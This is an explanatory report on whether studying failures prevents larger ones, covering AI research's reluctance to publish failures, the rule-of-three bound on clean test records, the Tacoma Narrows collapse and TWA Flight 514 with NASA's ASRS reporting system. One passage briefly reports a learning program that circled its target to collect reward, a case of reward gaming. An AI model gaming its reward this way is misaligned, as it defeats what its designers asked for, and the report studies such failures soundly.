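# Failure analysis of AI systems and whether it prevents larger mistakes

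## The argument for studying failures

Failure analysis is the work of finding out how and why something failed, in order to prevent similar failures. Engineers do it after a bridge falls or an aircraft crashes, and many hospitals and software companies have their own versions. The practice is newer and less consistent in artificial intelligence (AI). Since the 1970s, researchers have complained that the field publishes its successes and hides its failures, and some have also claimed that carefully studying small failures would prevent worse ones. The complaint is fairly easy to document, but the larger claim is harder to judge because it depends on several separate assumptions, which the people who make it tend to treat as one.

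In this report, a failure is any case in which a system does not do what its users or designers needed, whether or not it harms anyone. A failure mode is one way a system can fail. An incident is an event in which a system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. Root cause analysis means tracing a failure past its immediate trigger to the conditions that allowed it. Over-reliance means trusting a system more than its performance warrants, which organisations do as readily as individuals.

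*Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), a paper from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, includes the example of a driver who followed satellite navigation into a body of water. Suppose the map showed a boat ramp as a road. The wrong route is the failure, and mistaking a ramp for a road is the failure mode. An investigator who stops at the trigger will blame the driver for turning the wheel, but one who looks for root causes will ask how the ramp came to be marked as a road, what happened to earlier complaints about it, and why the driver believed the screen over the view through the windscreen, which is over-reliance. If the driver had braked at the water's edge, the event would have been a near miss. Investigators could have learned almost as much from it, but hardly anyone would have heard of it.

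### Complaints from inside the field

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) attacked his colleagues' habits. He placed AI on the border of crackpottery and described the field as defensive about that charge in public but privately proud of its weird ideas. Ireson-Paine's later appreciation, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, highlights the passage most relevant to failure, in which a researcher finds the shortcomings of version I of a program and then acts as though version II were already written. This inhibits further research because someone appears to have claimed the problem already, even though nobody has a better program or a proper account of why the old one fell short.

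McDermott closed by admitting that he had treated AI researchers very harshly, and by guessing that other fields would turn out to be just as bad. The guess has held up. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) cites a comparison from psychology in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 papers in a format where the journal guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Lee also cites a review by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim of 82 articles that applied machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, to the equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims rested on comparisons with weak rivals. The review covers only one subfield, and psychologists who choose the guaranteed format may also choose riskier hypotheses, though riskier hypotheses alone are unlikely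 to explain a drop from 96% to 44%.

The gap also appears in research on assistive technology, which people will depend on. *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024) covers 100 papers, of which 74 reported some measure of the system's performance and only 22 showed an example of the system failing. Most of the papers therefore give readers a score without an example to help them judge when to distrust the device.

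Some researchers tried to change what the field would print. According to *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Paul Cohen and Adele Howe urged their colleagues in 1988 to ask of every program under what circumstances it would not work. A year later Jaime Carbonell wrote an editorial in the journal *Machine Learning* describing four kinds of failure that deserved publication:

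- Limitation proofs show that a method cannot work. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that linear perceptrons, an early and simple kind of neural network, cannot tell certain simple patterns apart, and so exposed a whole line of research as futile.
- Application failures are methods that are sound on paper and disappoint in use. Explanation-based learning could make a problem-solving program worse as easily as better. Steven Minton and his colleagues had known this for some time, Carbonell wrote, but published it only after they had found a repair.
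- Competitive failures are methods that work but lose to something simpler. Carbonell offered one of his own, a search algorithm that he had published as a general method and that simpler ones beat at speech recognition.
- Replication failures are attempts to repeat a published experiment that give a different result.

Carbonell invited notes on methods that do not work because a two-page note could save other people months of work. His reasons did not include preventing accidents or harm.

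Much the same concern with progress motivated "What Went Wrong and Why", a symposium that AAAI, the main American society for AI research, held at Stanford in March 2006. In *The Voice of the Turtle*, Lenat wrote up his talk there as a top-ten list of things that had held the field back. AI Magazine (2008) published an issue on the same theme, with Lenat's article first. Michael Wooldridge contributed a piece on how needlessly heavyweight AI had harmed a startup, and Neil Jacobstein contributed "Often, It's not About the AI".

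One contributor to the symposium's proceedings, *What Went Wrong and Why*, doubted the premise, because saying that something went wrong with AI implies that things could have been better, and nobody had stated what better would be. The contributor's own answer was human-level AI, and they suspected that some of the others minded only that AI companies had not made enough money. The objection is fair, because every failure is judged against some standard. When a navigation system sends someone into a lake, asking what users and designers needed is enough to identify the failure. That question helps much less with a research programme, or with a product that gives its designers what they wanted and its users something else.

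MITRE shifted the argument from wasted effort to harm. In *AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them*, Rotner, Hodge and Danley (2020) observe that people avoid talking about failure because it makes them uncomfortable. They argue that sharing information about AI failures can help others prevent, anticipate or lessen later ones. The companion website, MITRE's *AI Fails*, ranks impact on people above accuracy or efficiency as the measure of a system. It draws on fields where failures are serious enough that people have studied them for decades, including aviation, the usual model.

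### Five steps

Put together, the case for studying AI failures runs like this:

1. A run of successes is weak evidence about how close a system is to failing.
2. A failure, if somebody takes it apart, reveals a mechanism.
3. Small failures share causes with large ones, so removing the cause of a small failure can prevent a large one.
4. The lesson reaches the people who need it, and they use it.
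5. People who know how a system fails stop relying on it too much.

Each step in this argument can fail even if the others hold. If small and large failures have different causes, studying the small ones prevents only repeats of those. If nobody acts on the lesson, it prevents nothing, however good the analysis. And a hospital that knows what a tool misses can work around the problem even when no engineer can fix it, so knowledge of failures might correct over-reliance without making the system any safer. Each step therefore needs its own test, on cases where somebody analysed a failure and enough time has passed to see what people did about it.

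### What a clean record is worth

The claim about successes has some simple mathematics behind it. Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, and testers run it n times without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that the clean run leaves plausible, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

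p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean trials the bound is 0.3%, since a system with that failure rate would still pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty. If people then use the system a million times a day, a 0.3% failure rate means 3,000 failures a day. Ten thousand clean trials still allow 300 a day, and lowering the bound to one a day would take three million trials without a failure.

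The true failure rate may be far below the 3/n bound, or even zero. But the bound holds only under conditions that AI systems often don't meet. The trials have to be independent, with the same chance of failure each time, so a thousand near-copies of one question amount to far fewer than a thousand trials. The trials also have to resemble real use, and somebody has to notice every failure. The system has to stay the same throughout, but MITRE points out that developers constantly update data and model versions, so a clean record may describe an earlier version. Most of these problems make the real uncertainty larger than 3/n. The bound also ignores severity, counting a fatal failure the same as a trivial one.

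The calculation uses only the count, but engineers usually know more than that. If they can explain why a design works, a short clean record may be enough. They cannot do this for many AI models, because even the designers may not know what drives a decision. They then have to rely on the record, which is not enough evidence by itself. Cummings (2021) argues in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* that a demonstration in which a system looks almost ready for use is no substitute for testing. A demonstration usually consists of a few trials in conditions that the company chose.

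If one of the 1,000 trials fails, the bound rises from about 0.30% to about 0.47%, so testers learn only a little more about the failure rate than they would from no failures. The failure is valuable because they can study how it happened. In one early experiment, a learning program that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a target rode in circles around it instead. One trial was enough to show that the designers had set a reward the program could collect without reaching the target.

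With enough such cases, researchers can look for patterns. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) started with a public list of more than 800 AI controversies and kept 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology itself had led to the reported harm. The researchers then tagged and regrouped these cases to identify a set of failure modes. The list came from journalism professionals, so failures that never reached the press are probably missing. The researchers also excluded failures in the surrounding organisation and infrastructure, which keeps the categories clear but omits much of what root cause analysis is meant to find.

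### From small failures to large ones

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes the link between small and large failures further than most. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists 16 failures, from a 1959 program that could not solve real-world problems to a fatal self-driving crash in 2016. All involve narrow systems, which are built for one kind of task. Yampolskiy argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to work across all domains, would contain everything that narrow systems do, so it would inherit all their ways of failing and add new ones where the old ones combine. He calls today's failures "just a warning" and expects failures to grow more frequent and more serious as capability grows.

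The list of 16 AI failures does not show that small failures foreshadow large ones. That would require finding the same mechanism in both, which a timeline cannot do. Its compilers see an exponential trend in the list, but ten of the entries date from 2015 and 2016, when more AI systems were in use and more reporters were covering them. The entries also vary widely in severity, from a program losing one game of Go to a death. The compilers' general rule, that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X, gives neither a rate nor a cause. It predicts that an AI doctor will misdiagnose some patients, but not which ones.

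Yet their reasoning also shows why the question of shared causes matters so much. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker hold that a single failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. Nobody could then learn from the large failure, and developers could not give an almost-finished version to advanced users to find the bugs, as software companies do. Any lessons would have to come from smaller failures beforehand. They are not hopeful even about that, because they also hold that every security system eventually fails. Taken literally, this means that studying failures could only delay the large one. In a later version of the argument, Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*, Yampolskiy cites the 2006 symposium as a sign that AI researchers see the importance of learning from what went wrong, but he repeats the general rule about X unchanged.

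### Getting the lesson to the right people

Most developers who could learn from someone else's failure were not there when it happened, and until recently they had no formal way to look it up. The AI Incident Database, described in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), aims to provide one. Finding out about failures may be easier than acting on the lessons. The developers in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) described missing tools, no agreed practice for monitoring a running system, and too little time and money. One said there was no specialist for AI safety.

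Lee thinks researchers left failures unpublished because finding a relevant one used to take more effort than trying again, and that large language models remove most of that effort because they can read a hundred thousand words in seconds. This is plausible, but Lee proposes experiments and reports none, and does not explain why busy researchers would write up their failures. Rewarding them for it could backfire. *Position* (2024), which argues that machine-learning venues should welcome negative results, recommends inviting authors to describe what did not work but not rating their papers more highly for it, in case some make up "fake failures". Lee also worries that a large number of careless failure reports might be worse than the current lack of them.

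### Too much trust, then too little

The last step in the argument concerns the people who use AI. MITRE's *The Cult of AI*, part of the *AI Fails* website, describes how inflated expectations lead first to over-reliance and later to rejection. People outside the field hear that a system has superhuman abilities and rests on mathematics, and conclude that it must be objective. Some become what MITRE calls "pixie dusters", who want to sprinkle AI on every problem. They may move a model that does well at one task to another without the right data, equipment or training. Others become "perfectionists", who will not accept a system until it meets an impossible standard.

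Amazon's attempt to automate hiring is one of MITRE's examples. In 2015 the company tried an AI meant to pick the best five candidates from a hundred résumés. The AI had learned from the company's earlier hires, and it strongly preferred men. Amazon made adjustments and then abandoned the project in 2017. MITRE suggests that the hope of a "holy grail" may have distracted the company from designing a more balanced process.

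People reject AI when an immature system behaves in an unexpected or dangerous way. The disappointed enthusiasts then turn down even applications that would have suited them, while the perfectionists never started using it. MITRE's historical example is the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel at which McDermott described deep unease among the more experienced researchers during a commercial boom. He feared a backlash in which nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and according to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), a new winter began about five years later. His forecast fits MITRE's account, though one good forecast does not prove it. In that account, the people who trust AI too much and the people who later refuse it entirely both fail to understand where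 the system works and where it does not.

A record of failures ought to supply that knowledge, but people may not act on it. MITRE reports an experiment in which researchers put 42 people into a simulated fire emergency with a robot that was supposed to escort them to an exit. Even after watching the robot go past obvious exits and get lost, 37 of the 42 kept following it. MITRE attributes this to people's tendency to assume automation is perfect and to defer to whatever looks like an expert. It recommends that developers record on standard forms what a system is and is not for, and that they involve users early in the process, though it concedes that checklists alone are not enough.

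## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge: how a run of successes led to a collapse

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and fell into Puget Sound four months later, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its designer had followed the accepted theory of the time, and the workmanship was good. The case is famous partly because Henry Petroski, a civil engineer and historian, used it repeatedly in his books to argue that success is a dangerous guide. It is also an awkward first test of the idea that studying failures prevents worse ones, because an engineer had studied this kind of failure a century earlier and designed against it.

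### Roebling and the wind

A suspension bridge's deck, which carries the road, hangs from cables strung between towers. Early suspension bridges were light and flexible. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* reports that ten in Europe and the United States collapsed or were seriously damaged in windstorms between 1818 and 1889. Many British engineers decided that suspension bridges could not carry trains. Robert Stephenson instead ran a railway across the Menai Strait in Wales through enormous iron tubes, at great expense.

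John Roebling, a German-born engineer working in America, studied what had caused the same collapses, and in an 1841 paper he identified storms as the greatest threat to suspension bridges. His remedy, as Petroski (2007) describes it, was a deck heavy enough that gusts could not easily move it and stiff enough to keep its shape, with diagonal cables called stays to check any motion that did start. Roebling's bridge over the Niagara Gorge, opened in 1855, was the first suspension bridge to carry trains. Stephenson had written to him that if it succeeded, his own bridge was "a magnificent blunder". The Brooklyn Bridge, which Roebling's son finished in 1883, has the same protections.

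Stiffness is resistance to changing shape. A plank laid flat across a gap sags when someone stands on it, but the same plank on its edge hardly bends. A stiffening truss, a framework of steel triangles along the side of the deck, resists bending in the same way. If the amount of steel in its top and bottom edges stays the same, its stiffness rises roughly with the square of its depth, so a truss 25 feet deep is nearly ten times as stiff as one 8 feet deep. A deck must also resist twisting, and a narrow, shallow one resists it very little.

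### Slimmer decks

Later designers gave up the stays first, then the trusses, and finally the weight. The Williamsburg Bridge in New York, opened in 1903, had no stays on its main span, but it did have trusses 40 feet deep, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Williamsburg Bridge*. Soon afterwards a new method of calculation, the deflection theory, made such deep trusses look wasteful. Josef Melan developed it in Austria, and Leon Moisseiff applied it to New York's Manhattan Bridge of 1909.

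The theory accounts for how the cables and deck work together. A truck can pull a lightly loaded cable out of shape, but it hardly disturbs one that already holds up thousands of tons of deck. The bridge's own weight helps keep it in shape under traffic, so a long, heavy bridge needs less truss. This is correct, and engineers still use the theory. But the designers of the time treated wind as a steady sideways push and left out the possibility that it could make the deck move up and down or twist.

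| Bridge | Opened | Main span | Depth of truss or girder | Depth to span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg | 1903 | 1,600 ft | 40 ft | 1:40 |
| George Washington | 1931 | 3,500 ft | no truss | about 1:350 |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 ft | 25 ft | 1:168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 ft | 11 ft | 1:209 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 ft | 8 ft | 1:350 |

The George Washington Bridge's ratio, given in STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC*, is the same as Tacoma's, but the wind hardly moved that bridge because it was much heavier. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* lists the George Washington deck at 31,000 pounds per foot and the Tacoma deck at less than 6,000. Tacoma was also very narrow, since traffic surveys justified only two lanes. Its width was 1/72 of its span, compared with 1/47 for the Golden Gate.

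Three engineers who reviewed the Tacoma plans in 1938 nevertheless cited the George Washington Bridge as proof that a truss could be unnecessary. STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022) quotes their reasoning, which was based on the weight of a bridge relative to its traffic. Tacoma did well by that measure, because its own weight accounted for about six-sevenths of the stress in the cables. But a two-lane bridge carries so few cars that it can do well while weighing very little, and it faces the same wind as a bridge with more lanes.

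The reviewers had not had time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses. They wrote that they had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff" and that the span could safely be longer. Moisseiff had been a consultant on the George Washington and Golden Gate bridges, but had never led the design of a suspension bridge. The reviewers relied on his record instead of checking the stresses, and that record came from heavier and wider bridges.

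Cost was another reason for choosing Moisseiff's design. Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had first designed a bridge with 25-foot trusses at an estimated cost of $11 million. Federal officials considered that too much, and Moisseiff offered a design for about $7 million. Eldridge had no theory of how wind makes a deck twist either, but his design kept the truss. Engineers who have since studied his design told WSDOT that it would still be standing.

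### Months of warnings

The deck began to bounce while workers were still building it. Moisseiff assured the contractors that this was not a problem. David Glenn, the federal field engineer, refused to accept the bridge because of what he called faults in its design, and his superiors overruled him. After the bridge opened, people drove across it for the ride and nicknamed it Galloping Gertie. Two other new bridges, the Bronx-Whitestone and one at Deer Isle in Maine, were also moving in the wind. Eldridge cited the Bronx-Whitestone when he told a newspaper that there was nothing unusual or dangerous about Tacoma's bounce.

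The bouncing and the collapse shared a root cause, a light and flexible deck, but the motion was different. For months the deck rose and fell in waves that stayed within limits. People saw the bridge survive this motion, but they had no experience of the twisting that destroyed it.

The bridge authority hired Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington to study the problem, and he tested a 54-foot model in a wind tunnel. Meanwhile, engineers tried hydraulic buffers, stays and tie-down cables, with little success. According to Live Science's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapses*, Farquharson's team finished its modelling on 2 November and found that side winds could make the deck twist. The team proposed deflectors to smooth the flow of air and thought they could install enough of them in ten days to make the bridge safe, but it collapsed five days after the modelling was finished.

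### How the wind brought it down

On the morning of 7 November the deck was rising and falling about 37 times a minute. Shortly after 10 o'clock a clamp on the north cable slipped, and the deck began to twist about its midpoint, tilting as much as 45 degrees each way. A 600-foot piece fell at about 11, and the rest of the main span followed within minutes. Nobody died. *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie* (Cheruku, 2018) notes that the designers had allowed for winds of 120 miles per hour, nearly three times the wind speed that morning.

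Cheruku shows why resonance, a common explanation for the collapse, does not fit. Resonance occurs when regular pushes match an object's natural rhythm, as when someone pushes a child on a swing. Wind flowing past a blunt object sheds swirls of air at a regular rate. At 42 miles per hour, this deck would shed about one a second, but it was twisting only about once every four seconds.

The twisting fed itself instead. As the deck tilted, it changed the flow of air around it, and the air then pushed it further in the direction it was already moving. A simplified version of Cheruku's model describes this through damping, the tendency of a motion to lose energy and die away:

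net damping = c − aU

U is the wind speed, a depends on the shape of the deck, and c is the bridge's own damping. When the wind speed is below c/a, each twist is smaller than the last. Above c/a, the net damping is negative and the twists grow until something breaks. Engineers call this flutter. In the model c equals 2ζ√(kJ), where ζ is the damping ratio, k is the stiffness against twisting, and J is the deck's inertia, which rises with its weight and width. A heavier or stiffer deck can therefore withstand a stronger wind before flutter begins. Roebling had provided for this without the equation.

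Engineers still disagree about parts of this, including why the motion changed from waves to twisting. The slipped clamp is the usual suspect.

### From a collapse to a rule

The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate. *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941) blamed the deck's extraordinary flexibility. In conclusions reprinted by STRUCTURE magazine (2022), the engineers said nobody had realised that forces known to have destroyed shorter, lighter bridges could affect one this big. They recommended more research, but thought engineers already knew enough to build safely in the meantime, though at greater cost. Engineers had made their bridges safer long before they could explain exactly what had gone wrong, as a proper theory of flutter in bridge decks came only with Robert Scanlan's work in 1971.

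The investigators were much gentler about the organisations involved, and found the federal agencies "entirely justified" in assuming that consultants of such reputation had produced an adequate design. Yet that assumption helps explain why nobody insisted on a thorough check. Othmar Ammann, one of the three investigators, had designed the George Washington Bridge and worked with Moisseiff on the Bronx-Whitestone, so he was judging an approach to bridge design that he had helped to create.

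The replacement bridge, opened in 1950, has four lanes and open trusses more than three times as deep as the old girders, with gratings in the roadway to let the wind through. WSDOT reports that it has never galloped, even in gusts of nearly 100 miles per hour. The Bronx-Whitestone's owners added a stiffening truss. *Errors Bridge Centuries* (Levitsky and Petroski, 2009) describes how the owners later replaced the truss with streamlined edges and devices that damp the deck's motion. The United States now requires a wind-tunnel test on a three-dimensional model for any bridge built with federal money.

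That requirement should last better than Roebling's advice did, because a compulsory test can reveal a dangerous deck even if its designer has never heard of Tacoma. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed a century of wind failures and concluded that engineers had forgotten them. The accounts were still in print, but leading designers of the 1930s blamed the old collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship, so they saw no reason to apply their lessons to modern bridges.

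### Does success cause failure?

Petroski argues that each success encourages engineers to leave a thinner safety margin next time. In *Success Through Failure* (Petroski, 2013), he imagines that the *Titanic* had missed its iceberg. Rival companies would have copied the proven ship with lighter hulls and fewer lifeboats, until one of the copies hit an iceberg. In *"Good Enough" Bridges Aren't Good Enough* (Petroski, 2016), he adds that engineers also inspect less carefully after a long run without trouble, much as people stop watching a machine that usually works, which psychologists call automation complacency. But he acknowledges in an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction that some engineers think that if no structures ever failed, we would be wasting money on excess strength.

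He often supports the claim with a pattern that Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker pointed out in 1977. Major bridge failures seemed to come about every 30 years:

| Bridge | Year | Type | Technical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, Britain | 1847 | Trussed iron girder | Cast-iron beams buckled sideways |
| Tay, Britain | 1879 | Truss | Design allowed too little for wind |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Cantilever | Compressed members buckled |
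| Tacoma Narrows, US | 1940 | Suspension | Wind set the deck in motion |
| Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | Steel box girder | Imperfect plates buckled |

Sibly and Walker suggested that 30 years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next. They offered the timing as a point for discussion more than a serious finding.

The five bridge failures give only four gaps, of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If failures arrived at random, once every 31 years on average, four gaps in a row between 28 and 33 years would occur only about once in 75,000 tries. But that figure is meaningful only if someone chose the list before looking at the dates. Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents, from which a researcher could draw up many other lists. Wind destroyed suspension bridges at Wheeling in 1854 and Niagara-Clifton in 1889, and neither is on the list.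 The American database in Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* shows failures every year, with a spike in 1993, the year of the great Mississippi floods.

The pattern implied another failure around 2000. In 1993 Petroski named the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs directly from its towers on straight cables, as the most likely to fail, but no such collapse occurred. In American Scientist (2004), he instead counted two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and London's Millennium Bridge, which closed three days after opening in June 2000 because it swayed. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and once the deck began to move they fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. The designers had left out those sideways forces, so the case resembles Tacoma. But neither bridge fell, so they should not count as confirming a forecast of a collapse.

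Petroski was even less strict about the Minneapolis highway bridge that collapsed in 2007. That year he said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that 2007 "might still be in the range". Brady reports that Petroski later excluded the collapse because undersized connecting plates caused it and it involved no new kind of behaviour. In 2016 he again used it as an example of the cycle. He has set the next test for around 2030, but his criteria are so flexible that some failure will probably seem to confirm the cycle.

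Sibly and Walker's explanation of the individual failures does not depend on the dates. They argued that in early versions of a design, some factor is too small to matter, so designers leave it out of their calculations. As later versions get longer or lighter, the factor grows until it determines whether the structure stands. Designers can't predict this from earlier successes, which all come from the range in which the factor was small, so the 3/n bound on a clean record doesn't help either. This can happen without complacency, though complacency makes it easier to ignore a bouncing deck.

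Petroski's stronger claim has less support. In *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012), he writes that increasingly daring projects "seem almost invariably to culminate in a colossal failure", but his evidence comes mostly from designs that did. A fair test would also count designs that engineers pushed further without disaster. Cable-stayed bridges may be one example. Engineers first intended them for spans of up to 1,200 feet but had passed 3,000 feet by 2006, and many had cables that shook in the wind. At China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, engineers fitted a damper to one cable, saw it hang still while the cables around it swayed, and put dampers on the hundreds of others. This did not reassure Petroski, who thought such repairs had worked so well that bridge builders now expected to be able to fix any new bridge that moved, without fully understanding why it did.

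## TWA Flight 514: a near miss that was not shared, and the reporting system that followed

Airline crews fly the same approaches every day, so a mistake that ends in a crash has often happened before without hurting anyone. On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

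American aviation's main system for reporting near misses grew out of that coincidence. The official accident report confirms the story but also describes several earlier warnings, including one from TWA.

### Cleared for the approach

Flight 514 was bound for Washington National Airport, but strong crosswinds had stopped landings there, so the crew diverted to Dulles. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the rest from the plane's recorders and testimony. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the plane was at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles out when the controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12. The captain said 1,800 feet was the bottom, and the first officer immediately started down.

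That altitude was safe only on the last part of the approach, past a point called Round Hill. Before that point, the ground rose to almost 1,800 feet. The approach chart showed the minimum altitudes on the routes to Round Hill in its plan, the view from above. Its profile, the view from the side, left Round Hill out and showed only the 1,800 feet. During the descent the captain noticed that the plan gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one route. He decided it did not apply because the plane was not on that route, and told the others that the clearance allowed them to go lower. The plane then sank slightly below 1,800 feet in turbulence. An alarm warned the crew about the ground seven seconds before impact.

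The controller had expected the crew to follow the altitudes on the chart. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and employs the controllers, told controllers to state altitude limits for a "radar arrival", but had never defined the term. Pilots had got used to controllers sending them below the charted minimums, because controllers worked from a second set of safe altitudes that pilots could not see. The captain seems to have assumed that a controller watching him on radar would not clear him until it was safe to descend. This was over-reliance, though it came from long experience of a service that normally worked.

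The NTSB's five members split three to two over the cause. The majority blamed the crew's decision to descend, but traced it to unclear procedures that left pilots and controllers with different ideas of each other's responsibilities. The two dissenters didn't think terminology was a problem, and argued that the controller had failed to give an altitude limit that the existing rules required and that the pilot had failed to follow the chart or ask. The majority came closer to a root cause, since other controllers testified that they would have handled the flight in much the same way. But the dissenters were right that a question from the pilot would have been enough to prevent the crash. About half an hour before it, another airline pilot approaching from the northwest received a similar clearance, asked about the minimum altitude, and landed safely with radar guidance.

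### Who had been warned

The near miss became known because in January 1974 an airline had begun letting its pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. The NTSB does not name the airline, but NASA's newsletter *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies it as United. In October a crew reported that they had descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles from the airport's radio beacon. They had looked at the profile and overlooked the higher minimum on the plan, and realised this only when they reviewed the approach after landing.

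When United investigated, it contacted FAA staff at the Dulles tower and came to believe that controllers would in future issue the clearance about 30 nautical miles out, which would still have left the mountain ahead of the plane. It also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly, so the airline decided it didn't need to recommend any changes. The pilots' readings were weak evidence. Even ten correct readings in a row would have been consistent with one crew in four misreading the chart, and a pilot studying a chart on the ground has more time than one descending through cloud.

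United sent its own crews a notice saying that "cleared for approach" generally meant they were on their own, and that they should check the other minimum altitudes before starting down. Flight 514's captain needed that advice, but *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* confirms that other airlines were not informed. The FAA did hear about the incident, but it said it didn't know what to do with the information, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, the main American association of private pilots.

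The FAA had also received more general warnings. In 1967 the US Air Force questioned who was responsible for keeping a plane clear of the ground during these approaches. In July 1970 TWA wrote to the FAA that the confusion over clearances was potentially disastrous. That December the FAA sent its controllers a notice warning of the misunderstanding, but cancelled it six months later. At the hearing on the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known of any potential misunderstanding.

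United's failure to share its warning, the usual lesson drawn from Flight 514, was only part of what went wrong. The warning was specific and recent, so it might well have saved the flight. But TWA had already understood the general danger and told the regulator, without any lasting result. A better way to pass on warnings would have helped United's notice reach other airlines, but it would have done little to give TWA's report a lasting effect.

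After the crash, the FAA made several changes at once. It told controllers to include altitude limits in such clearances, ordered airlines to fit alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and began adding an altitude alarm to controllers' radar. These measures do not depend on a pilot remembering a notice. Because of them, later improvements cannot be credited to incident reporting alone.

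### How the reporting system works

The FAA announced a national reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the FAA saw this problem and asked NASA to run the programme instead. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and its researchers wanted the data on human error. The FAA funded the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

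Anyone can file a report. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at over 2.3 million. Of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, 4,695 came from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,418 from private and other general-aviation pilots, and 1,302 from flight attendants. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent between 230 and 270 each.

This is blameless reporting, which means that people can report errors without punishment, within set limits. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the terms. A pilot who broke a rule will not receive a fine or a suspension if:

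- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

If the FAA hears about the event some other way, it can still investigate and record a violation, but filing a report spares the pilot the penalty. The FAA has also promised not to ask NASA for reports or use them for enforcement, except those about crimes or accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached. For every other report, NASA returns the strip carrying the reporter's name and keeps no copy, so the pilot has proof of filing and NASA has no name to disclose.

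According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. They group reports of the same event and may telephone the reporter for details. If they see a hazard, they send an alert to whoever has the authority to fix it. After pilots described confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, for instance, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. In another case, an FAA office found that a chart for pilots differed from the controllers' version and arranged a correction.

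ASRS can send alerts about hazards but cannot order anyone to act on them. In *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a report on the first quarter of operation, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) counted 130 alerts, which drew 108 responses. Recipients were taking action on 70. Response rates were later lower, at between 24% and 36% a year from 1999 to 2006, according to an older edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying, but NASA often could not know.

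ASRS reports influence rule changes indirectly. Officials drafting a rule can ask ASRS to search its reports and summarise what crews have experienced, and ASRS staff also publish studies of recurring problems. NASA says the system contributed a good deal to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential tasks and conversation during critical parts of a flight.

NASA wrote in 1996 that the reporting system had saved lives "without any doubt", and in 2026 that the number of accidents it has prevented is unknowable. That number can't be worked out from the reports because people submit them voluntarily. A rise in reports about one airport may mean that it has become more dangerous, or only that more people there have started reporting. Collecting a lot of data also doesn't guarantee good analysis. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* quotes an official audit that found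 the FAA had no integrated way of analysing its data on aircraft and vehicles that enter runways by mistake.

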